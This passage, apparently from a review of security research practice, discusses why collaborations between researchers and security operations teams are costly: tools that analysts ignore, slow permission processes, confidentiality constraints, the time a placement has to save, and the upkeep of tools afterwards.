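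Even when researchers and security teams cooperate, analysts may not use the tool. Nyre-Yu and colleagues worked with a security team at Sandia, but its analysts seldom opened the explanation tool. The researchers might have learned what the analysts needed if they had worked alongside them beforehand.

Formal cooperation is not always necessary. Graham wrote a spam filter for his own mail, so he was both its developer and its user. Mail providers and antivirus companies employ both developers and operators. A researcher who builds an intrusion detector usually has neither arrangement, so outside cooperation is much more important.

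### What cooperation costs

A 2022 Dagstuhl working group considered why researchers seldom experiment on real systems. The system's owner may not reply to a request for permission. Getting permission can take months and usually involves signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers who go ahead without it may face legal trouble when they publish. The owner may also update the system before the experiment ends, making the results obsolete.

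Researchers may gain little from studying real systems. The group pointed to four papers on weaknesses in such systems, none of which had reached 60 citations by July 2022. Once the owners had fixed the weaknesses, other researchers could not reproduce the attacks or try to improve on them. Four papers are too few to show that such work always attracts less attention, but a doctoral student who needs publications might reasonably choose to study a public dataset instead.

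Security teams, for their part, have to give outsiders access to confidential systems and spend time teaching them. Vendors risk bad publicity, which is why Bridges and colleagues had to keep product names secret. Such secrecy makes it easier for an organisation to take part, but readers are less able to check the results or judge whether they apply to their own centre.

Even a successful placement has to save a lot of time to justify the work put into it. Two students working full time for six months put in about 1,800 hours. If all 18 participants in the study by Hahn and colleagues used the tools, each would have to save 100 hours, or about two hours a week for a year, to make up for that work. This does not include the time analysts spent on demonstrations and examples. Research grants supported the project, so the company did not pay the full cost, but a company repeating it without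 a university would have to.

Someone also has to maintain the tools afterwards. The search tool depends on current examples, and both the log system and the company's network will change. If nobody at the company has time to update the tool, analysts may stop using it for the same reason they disliked the first version.
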